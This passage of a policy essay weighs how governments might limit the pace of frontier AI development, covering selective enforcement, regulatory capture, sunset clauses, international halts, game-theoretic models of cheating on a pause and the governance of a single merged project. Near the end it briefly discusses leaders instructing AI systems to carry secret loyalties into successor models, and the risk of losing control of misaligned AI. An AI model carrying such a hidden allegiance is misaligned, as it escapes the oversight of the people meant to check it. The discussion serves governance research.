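The US government has already shown that it can single out one developer. *The Captured Exception*, a Harmonious Discourse essay that strongly criticises the practice, describes a one-page letter that the Commerce Secretary sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The letter required an individual export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign engineers in California, could use two models that the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide. According to the essay, the letter gave no reason, and competitors with comparable models received no such order. Ten days before the letter, the President had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI.

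Leicht's *Locked Down*, an essay on the government's growing control of AI, reports that officials accepted the release of the model Fable 5 only after difficult rounds of negotiation about its safeguards. It also says the government stopped Anthropic from widening access to another programme and asked OpenAI to hold back a series of models. Developers complied partly because they feared harsher measures.

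The government's defenders can reply that a dangerous system may appear before anyone can write rules for it. Harmonious Discourse takes this argument seriously and cites the philosopher John Locke, who thought a ruler could rightly pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading. But Locke also warned that when a good ruler uses such power, it sets a precedent that a bad ruler can use.

The main remedy for political favouritism is simple rules that are published in advance and bind everyone. The strongest argument for the AI Futures Project's limits on computing power is that they would be rules of this kind. Amodei would allow the government to block releases only over his four dangers, and would add protections against favouritism. Officials could still inspect one company closely and ignore another, so companies also need a court that can overturn unfair decisions. The export-control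 statute exempts decisions like the June letter from the ordinary requirements for public consultation and judicial review. A pacing law would have to provide for review explicitly.

Judicial review can reduce safety by delaying enforcement. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that a single district judge can suspend a federal rule while a company challenges it. A developer with enough money could use the courts to keep training through the months when a pause mattered most. One compromise would be to keep an order in force during an expedited appeal, with a deadline for the court's decision.

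### Capture and the cost of compliance

Established companies can also influence the regulator. The essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued against an early proposal for regulating frontier AI, saying it would give only a few companies access to the most capable models and make their dominance permanent. Those companies could then shape what people believe through services whose workings outsiders could not examine. The essay's objection was to rules that restrict who may hold a powerful model. A limit on the speed of development need not do that, though it could have a similar effect if only the largest companies can afford to comply.

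Companies are most likely to capture a regulator that depends on them for expertise and relies on judgement. The AI Futures Project expects developers to press assessors to call their models safe, and doubts that an institution could easily resist this pressure. Several separate assessors would be harder to win over than one. Amodei would allow assessments by either a government agency or private evaluators that the government licenses and inspects. A company that can choose its own private evaluator will be tempted to look for the most lenient one.

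Assessors also need access that the company can't withdraw. METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's post predicted that a company would narrow such access as soon as an audit might delay its training. Another reader suggested copying bank supervision, where examiners have a legal right to enter and can arrive unannounced.

Small companies may struggle even under a rule that applies the same percentages to everyone. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of computing power and must devote 70 percent of what they use to customers and 25 percent to published safety research. An established company with enough customers can spend 5 units on capability research. A newcomer whose customers need only 10 units can use about 14, which leaves 0.7 for capability research, about a seventh as much. A company that wants to build its first good model before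 looking for customers could do almost no research.

The usual remedy is a threshold that exempts small developers. Amodei would require tests only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. But as algorithms improve, developers can train dangerous models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold gradually exempts them. Carlsmith therefore suggests tightening limits on computing power over time. This would also bring smaller companies under the rules. A regulator could reduce the burden on them by charging fees in proportion to revenue and letting newcomers count chips they rent out towards their share for customers.

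### Security agencies and state control

Security measures could concentrate power even if nobody intends it. Leicht expects officials to react to one threat at a time, such as the theft of a model or its use in a cyberattack, and to add a restriction each time. He thinks each step will look reasonable but that the steps together could bring frontier development under state control. Developers would end up asking permission before releasing a model, and cloud companies before hosting one.

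Leicht singles out Executive Order 14409, the June order on AI and cybersecurity. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to define which models concern national security, and lets companies voluntarily show the government those models about four weeks before release. An agency with early access can delay the tests until the company gives way, without formally refusing a model. The criteria for choosing models are to be secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell a safety decision from a political one. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence and could use the models itself, so it lacks the neutrality that Carlsmith's argument requires.

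Leicht therefore wants to divide the work. Civilian agencies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, would keep a role, and outside evaluators would build expertise to rival that of the intelligence agencies. Whistleblowers, including those who work on military contracts, would have stronger protection. A separate body might investigate accidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aircraft. Leicht admits that a hostile government could override all of this, so he aims only to make taking control less attractive.

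A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless somebody renews it, is another possible safeguard. Carlsmith mentions such clauses only for international bodies, but they also suit domestic pacing, since the AI Futures Project thinks pacing can gain only about a year before China catches up. American history suggests that an expiry date is a weak check if the person who holds the power can extend it. The statute behind export controls lapsed in 2001, according to Harmonious Discourse, and presidents kept the controls going by declaring an emergency and renewing it every year until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. Of the 77 emergencies that presidents had declared under one economic-powers act, 46 were still in force in autumn 2025. A pacing law should therefore lapse unless the legislature votes to renew it.

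An automatic expiry could also cause a sudden rush. If a company's computing power grows during a pause, it can switch far more chips to research on the day the law expires than it had when the pause began. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by relaxing the limits in stages.

### What the law required in late 2026

None of the main laws on frontier AI limited how fast a company could develop it. The European Union's AI Act came closest. It requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report incidents, and Article 93 allows the European Commission to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power covers only what a company sells in Europe, although a developer might slow down to avoid losing that market.

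American state laws relied mainly on disclosure. Amodei calls California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 transparency laws, and says Anthropic supported this approach because it would make companies reveal their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents while the risks were still unclear. He now considers it inadequate. According to a reader of the AI Futures Project's post, California also requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from models that companies use internally, which informs the state about systems the public can't see. New York's law was not yet in force, and Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027.

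These laws add some compliance costs but create no gatekeeper. They might help a later regulator by showing which risks companies have found, though they depend heavily on what the companies choose to report. The June executive order and the White House Accord were both voluntary. The federal government's strongest instrument was the export-control letter, which stopped Anthropic from offering two models but not from training new ones. In late 2026, the United States therefore already faced the risk of selective enforcement but had no limit on the pace of AI development.

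People disagree about how quickly that could change. The AI Futures Project claims that the government could impose pacing with little preparation. The lawyerly reader replied that no existing statute mentions limits on training or computing power. He noted that the Supreme Court had recently rejected, by six votes to three, the use of emergency economic powers to impose peacetime tariffs, and that the Defense Production Act exists to increase production rather than reduce it. He estimated that a new statute and the rules to apply it would take four to six years. The AI Futures Project's staff expect AI to automate all software engineering sometime between 2027 and 2030, so the law could easily arrive too late.

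Another reader answered that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the Covid pandemic. But passing laws that quickly is also risky. Leicht cites the Patriot Act, rushed through after the 2001 attacks, as a law that moved power to the executive. He would rather Congress passed a modest bill soon, and favours the FRONTIER Act, proposed by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, which would give independent evaluators a formal role.

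## International enforcement and the single project

A national law can't restrain developers in other countries, and it may raise the danger if they keep racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If both race, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is 80 percent. That chance rises to 97 percent if only the leader adopts a ceiling on risk, and to 87 percent if only the leader adopts a lag on research models. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, which lets the follower catch up with no limits of its own. Rules that set minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly, and one of them cuts the chance to 41 percent.

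A government therefore has good reason to want its rival restrained too. Carlsmith expects restraining another state to be much harder than regulating companies at home, partly because rival states have no neutral third party to judge whose AI is safe.

### Why approval requires sharing secrets

A lasting scheme of restraint has to stop dangerous work and approve work that has become safe enough, which Carlsmith calls red-lighting and green-lighting. A domestic regulator can do both without building AI, because companies trust its staff not to pass their secrets to competitors.

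Suppose the United States wants to take the next step in AI development and submits its safety case to an international body. The assessors would need to know much about how the Americans built and trained the system. Some assessors would be Chinese or might secretly work for China, so the American government would expect its methods to reach Beijing at once. If China also had a hidden project running on chips that inspectors had missed, the leak would speed up that project and shorten the time for which anyone could safely pause. China would have the same worry about its own submissions. Each government would therefore want to tell the assessors less than they need to responsibly approve a system.

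Governments could avoid the problem by sharing their methods freely, but the leading country would then give up its lead in algorithms and would not get it back if the agreement collapsed. Carlsmith expects national security officials to resist this strongly, though sharing would matter less if their secrets were leaking anyway. Governments could also agree to stop without any procedure for approving further work. They would then not need to share secrets, but they would have no agreed way to start again. He also mentions AI-assisted evaluation, but each government would have to trust the AI doing it.

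The two remaining solutions concentrate power. A dominant state could assess its own systems and forbid all others, or all developers could merge into a single project, so that the people judging a system would already have access to its secrets.

| Design | Who decides when work stops and restarts | Who holds the most capable AI | Who could resist an abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual halt with verification | The governments that signed, each able to refuse a restart | Each country keeps what it had | The other governments |
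| Limits imposed by one state or coalition | That state or coalition | That state or coalition | Its own courts, legislature and public |
| Single project | The project's governors | The project | Courts, legislatures, partner countries, and any rival left outside |

### Policing algorithms

Enforcing limits on chips requires inspectors in data centres. Limits on algorithms are harder to enforce because someone has to know what researchers are working on, and a small team can make progress without a large building or unusual electricity use. Carlsmith thinks the United States might become confident that China was building no new data centres, but could hardly rule out a secret state programme to improve algorithms. He compares the problem to the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacked effective means of verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme at many facilities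 for years despite the ban.

To be highly confident that nobody was doing such research, an enforcer would need to watch researchers and their computers around the world. Carlsmith finds this much more frightening than monitoring chips, even if AI systems did the watching and protected privacy. The enforcer would have the reach of an intelligence service as well as the power to block AI projects.

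Without such surveillance, the race could continue in secret. Each government might want everyone to stop improving algorithms, but since it can't check whether its rival has stopped, it expects the rival to continue and does the same. Carlsmith warns that this could happen even if both governments accept the danger of extinction.

He proposes focusing on chips and tightening the limits on them as algorithms improve. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He doubts this would work for decades, but thinks the first few years are the most valuable for safety research.

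### A halt that both sides can check

The research institute MIRI favours a halt by agreement. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, divide it into two stages. The first is to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world stop frontier AI development if it chose to. The second is a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that would use this machinery and last until researchers have good reason to believe that work can resume without catastrophe. Barnett and Scher warn that this could take decades.

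Governments could build the Off Switch before they agree on how dangerous AI itself is, because the same monitoring would help against terrorists and destabilising military projects. Each government could see how the other was using its chips but would not control the other's systems.

Some tools for enforcing an international agreement on AI would reveal very little about a developer's work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a registry of advanced chips, with random audits to check that none have gone missing. An auditor could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to solve it in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing about the content of its work. Future chips might block a large training run until every party to an agreement had signed for it, which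 Belfield compares to distributing a veto. Engineers would first have to build that feature into new chips without making them slower or less secure.

Such tools are better suited to enforcing a halt than to managing a restart. They show whether a training run is happening but not whether the resulting system would be safe, so the secrecy problem returns when one side asks permission to continue. Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan describes, addresses this by making research transparent. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres throughout. The plan would require both countries to give up more secrecy than any two rival powers have accepted for a technology this valuable.

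If a government expelled the inspectors, the other governments would need some way to respond. Carlsmith suggests that the parties could put approved data centres where an attack could reach them.

Barnett and Scher rate the halt against the alternatives. They use "bad lock-in" to mean that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
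|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project, which races and then controls AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch, much like today's regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage, where countries deter each other by threatening attacks on AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are judgements by Barnett and Scher, who already favour a halt. Yet they rate a halt no better than light regulation for lock-in (the last column). Their case for a halt rests on the other three risks.

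### Whether rival states would accept a halt

Racing states might accept a moratorium out of self-interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that pauses works more slowly but with complete safety, and it may still get there first. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control, which ruins both states. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure after reviewing surveys of AI researchers.

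In the harshest version, a safe win is worth 1, losing the race to a safe rival is worth 0, and losing control is worth −C. C is 0 for a government that considers extinction no worse than defeat. The table gives the values of C at which the states' behaviour changes, calculated from the paper's formulas. "Uncertainty" is how unsure the states are about whether superintelligence can be built and what it would take.

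| Situation | Both race if C is | Between these values | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level states, little uncertainty | Below 1.6 | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | Above 8.9 |
| Level states, more uncertainty | Below 0.8 | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | Above 2.2 |
| One state well ahead, more uncertainty | Below 0.7 | The leader pauses and the follower races | Above 1.6 |

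For evenly matched states, the middle range is a stag hunt. The bottom row shows what can happen when a leader pauses alone. A leader with a 73 percent chance of winning can find it worthwhile to pause whatever its rival does, while the follower takes advantage by racing. The leader's chance of winning then falls to 56 percent. Pausing is still its best choice at those values, because racing would add to a danger it takes seriously.

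Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of C is rising. They cite opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes several governments have set up since. This evidence shows growing concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still think that defeat by China would be almost as bad as losing control of AI. The paper had not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a moratorium. The game also assumes that pausing removes all risk and that each state chooses only once, so no state can promise to pause and then cheat.

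### How growing computing power undermines a pause

Gan models cheating on an agreement in which the leader and the follower both stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. If the follower secretly resumes capability research, it needs time to reach the level where the leader stopped, which gives the leader a chance to discover the cheating and restart.

At the beginning of the pause, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up. About four fifths of its progress comes from copying the leader's advances, and copying slows as the gap closes. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

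Gan then asks how much monitoring the two governments would pay for. In his example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a mutual race is worth 1.0, and successful cheating is worth 3.2 to the cheater. If inspectors expose the cheating in time, the other side restarts and both fall back to 1.0. Monitoring that finds a hidden programme faster costs more, and the most either country will pay buys a system that takes 18 months on average to find one.

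| Month of the pause | Time a cheat needs to catch up | Slowest average detection that still deters cheating | Would both governments pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

Voluntary cooperation becomes impossible in month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. If both sides also promised to do the same safety research, and this was verified along with the pause, cooperation would be more valuable and would last until month 25.5.

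The detection times look surprisingly slow because Gan requires only that a country not gain from cheating on average. At the start, a 32 percent chance of finding a secret programme in time is enough, which leaves the cheat a 68 percent chance of success. A cautious government would want better odds, but to cut the cheat's chance to 10 percent, inspectors would have to find a hidden programme in about five months on average. By Gan's formulas, that would cost more than three times what either country is willing to pay.

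The countries in the example also have unequal computing power. If the follower had as much as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the original monitoring cost. This poses a difficulty for plans that depend on the United States and China, which are close competitors.

No evidence supports the values Gan assigns to winning, losing and monitoring, so the dates illustrate a mechanism and don't forecast how long a treaty would last. The example also assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen position is decisive in itself. In his figures, a follower that cheats for all 36 months overtakes that position, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final milestone first.

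Catch-up time shrinks only because chips accumulate, so an agreement that also stopped countries from installing more chips would keep the time to respond from shrinking. The registry and audits that Belfield describes would be more useful for this than a rule that covers only training runs.

Mutual restraint would be very valuable if it held. In Gan's main case, a two-year mutual pause with safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent. That assumes the first country to finish can protect everyone from the second country's systems. If the second country also finishes and its systems pose their full danger, the chance is 79 percent. A pause that ends in another race may therefore achieve little unless the countries also agree on what happens afterwards.

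### One state imposes the limits

In MIRI's US National Project scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI, turns it into a decisive advantage, and uses that advantage to control AI development worldwide without needing its rivals' trust. Barnett and Scher list seven requirements for success. The project must keep its lead, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, avoid building misaligned AI, convert its capabilities into a decisive advantage, and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all seven would be about 21 percent.

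Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that once it was clear the United States would win the AI race, it should offer China a guarantee against interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of AI. Carlsmith cites this proposal alongside Amodei's coalition of democracies. China could not enforce the American promises, so it would depend on the next American government's willingness to keep them. Carlsmith's worry about a dominant enforcer also applies to democratic coalitions.

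A balance of threats would avoid putting anyone in charge. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2025 that rival powers might hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to military supremacy. This needs no treaty, which Carlsmith counts as a serious advantage. But he thinks it looks dangerously unstable, since it fails as soon as one country learns to defend its data centres. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing the models but poor enough to let rival governments see and attack them.

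### Merging the developers

Belfield wants the United States to run frontier development jointly with allies and companies. Members might include Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, along with firms such as Nvidia, Alphabet and OpenAI. He mainly compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led. Allied countries paid part of the cost and received tiered access. He admits that the F-35 was notorious for delays and overspending.

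The partnership would begin with a pilot project, ordering the next generation of advanced chips before anybody else could. If the pilot succeeded, the members would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger stage. Governments would not ban private developers from training frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Once the partnership had moved on to newer chips, companies could have the old ones. They could still build smaller models, or products based on the partnership's models.

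Belfield acknowledges that a joint project would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". If the four were equal, the Herfindahl index of concentration would rise from 2,500 to 10,000. He argues that rising costs were already leaving only the largest technology companies and their partners at the frontier, and that a joint project should be compared with a single company or a single country in the same position. He ranks the joint project best of the three for safety, legitimacy, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility.

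He argues that having many participants guards against misuse, because it is harder to abuse power secretly when several governments, companies and investors expect to be kept informed. He wants to avoid repeating the Manhattan Project, whose managers hid its funding from Congress and the vice president. After the war, the United States also denied the atomic bomb to Britain and Canada, which had contributed scientists and research.

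The allies in Belfield's partnership would have limited power to prevent something similar. He expects Washington to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others, since votes could lead to deadlock. Members could complain or leave, and the Netherlands could seriously disrupt the project by withholding chipmaking equipment, as could Taiwan by withholding chips. But Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies could break away, because they depend on the United States for defence against China. Their threat to leave would also matter less once the project had the chips it needed. He therefore asks for strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

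Belfield would leave China out of the partnership because he considers the risk of espionage too high. The partnership could share some information with Beijing, such as the timing of training runs and edited safety results, to show that it was not preparing a surprise attack. China would still have reason to race, so merging the Western developers would end the race among them but not the race with China, which matters most to governments.

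Forethought's essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considered the same choice. It found the overall effect of merging very unclear, with uncertain consequences for racing and for security against theft, but tentatively opposed merging because a single project would concentrate power. Belfield's reply that costs are concentrating the industry anyway has some force when the choice is between one joint project and one company, but much less while several companies can still afford to compete, as they could in 2026.

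### Protecting a single project from its own leaders

If governments merge AI developers into a single project, the checks that competitors used to provide have to come from within that project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how such a project might be governed, but takes no position on whether the United States should run one.

Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or block major decisions. The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board before training a model, after the main phase of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or data. Each step would need approval from a supermajority of the board. Stopping would be much easier, because any member of the technical staff could immediately halt a training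 run if they saw an extreme danger, and only longer pauses would need approval from senior people. The President could also order a halt.

Because one person can stop the work but only a large majority can continue it, nobody gains much by taking control of a single office. Requiring approval before internal use is especially valuable because it limits the exclusive access that could help a group seize power.

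Hastings-Woodhouse adds an internal audit team, a separate team to estimate risks, and a channel for staff to object anonymously and have someone else present their case. She models this on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Another division would plan for emergencies, including model theft, an adversary building AGI, and an internal power grab.

These measures work best when the leaders want to hear bad news. She cites a government system for urgent intelligence that cut the time to alert the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Faster warnings to the President would not help if the President were abusing the project. A board could resist only if the President couldn't replace its members, and it would need to report to Congress and the courts as well as to the executive.

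Hidden loyalties would be even harder to catch. Davidson and colleagues worry that a leader could tell AI systems to build a secret allegiance into their successors. The board would judge each model largely on evidence from the teams that built it, and the merger would have removed the rival laboratories whose experts might have found the problem. Requiring several independent groups to train and test the models would restore part of that check but lose some of the efficiency that made merging attractive.

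### When the pause itself concentrates power

The AI researcher Nora Belrose objected to pauses of every kind in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued, among other things, that chips and ideas pile up during a pause and developers can use them all at once when it ends, which makes a sudden jump in capabilities more likely. One or a few AI systems might then quickly become far more capable and gain immense power. Carlsmith also lists this kind of build-up among the ways restraint could do harm.

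Gan's formula for finishing dates shows how large the jump could be if computing power doubles every six months during the pause and only chips limit the speed of progress afterwards.

| Length of the pause | Time from restart to the end of the takeoff period |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months |
| 5 years | 1 month |

After a five-year pause, a developer that restarted one month before its rivals could finish before they restarted. Safety research during the pause would make its systems less dangerous in themselves, but its rivals would have almost no time to respond. Real developers would also face other delays, such as slow experiments and data shortages, so these figures are probably too extreme.

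The objection is strongest against a pause that ends on a set date. Carlsmith argues for continuing restraint that requires approval for each new level of capability, so there is no single moment when the race resumes. Freezing the number of chips would also prevent most of the build-up, but it would be a much greater sacrifice for countries that use the same chips for ordinary business.

Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) raised the opposite worry in *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause* (2023). He thought a pause might never end, and that an indefinite pause would be much worse than a brief one, partly because it would need extremely strong enforcement worldwide. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call for a ban that could become indefinite. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and strong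 public support, and either condition might never be met.

Enforcement gets harder every year as algorithms improve. If training efficiency doubled each year, about 100 chips could match GPT-6 Astra's run on 100,000 of the same chips after ten years, and if it tripled, about two could. Progress would slow if governments banned the research, so these figures may overstate the problem. But inspectors who start with a few enormous data centres could eventually need access to ordinary offices and homes.

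Carlsmith partly agrees, noting that more permanent restraint requires more restrictive and possibly more dangerous enforcement. He also rejects waiting for something like a formal proof of safety, because the benefits of each further year of delay have to outweigh the harms. MIRI's willingness to wait for decades is harder to defend on this point, and its own middling rating for lock-in reflects the difficulty.

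### Dividing and limiting the enforcer's power

Supporters of enforced restraint can reply with Katzke and Futerman's argument that racing also concentrates power, in the hands of the winner. This is a good reply to the claim that only restraint concentrates power, but it doesn't show which danger is worse. That depends on whether the alternative to a treaty is several competing developers or one runaway winner.

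Another reply, from Carlsmith, is that delay gives societies time to adapt their checks and balances. Legislatures could use the time to decide who may command automated forces, and outside auditors could learn to detect hidden loyalties. But if a government enforces a pause without passing such laws, it would end the pause with stronger surveillance and the same weak safeguards.

Several independent bodies could share enforcement. One could count chips, another could judge safety cases, and governments could decide on sanctions, so that no single organisation would both see everything and have the power to punish. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight this way, along with transparency rules and sunset clauses. Dividing the work helps less with limits on algorithmic research, because whoever monitors the researchers holds most of the power that people fear.

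An expiry date has a further advantage between rivals. In Gan's model, a cheat can't gain from overtaking the leader if the pause ends before it catches up. When catching up takes 12 months, the leader can agree to a pause shorter than that even if its inspectors are poor. To renew the pause, both governments would have to confirm that nobody had advanced in the meantime. The next period would also have to be shorter, because after a year of growth in computing power a cheat would need only 8.6 months to catch up. Short periods would also force governments to decide repeatedly whether the enforcers should keep their powers, though a dispute over any renewal could restart the race.
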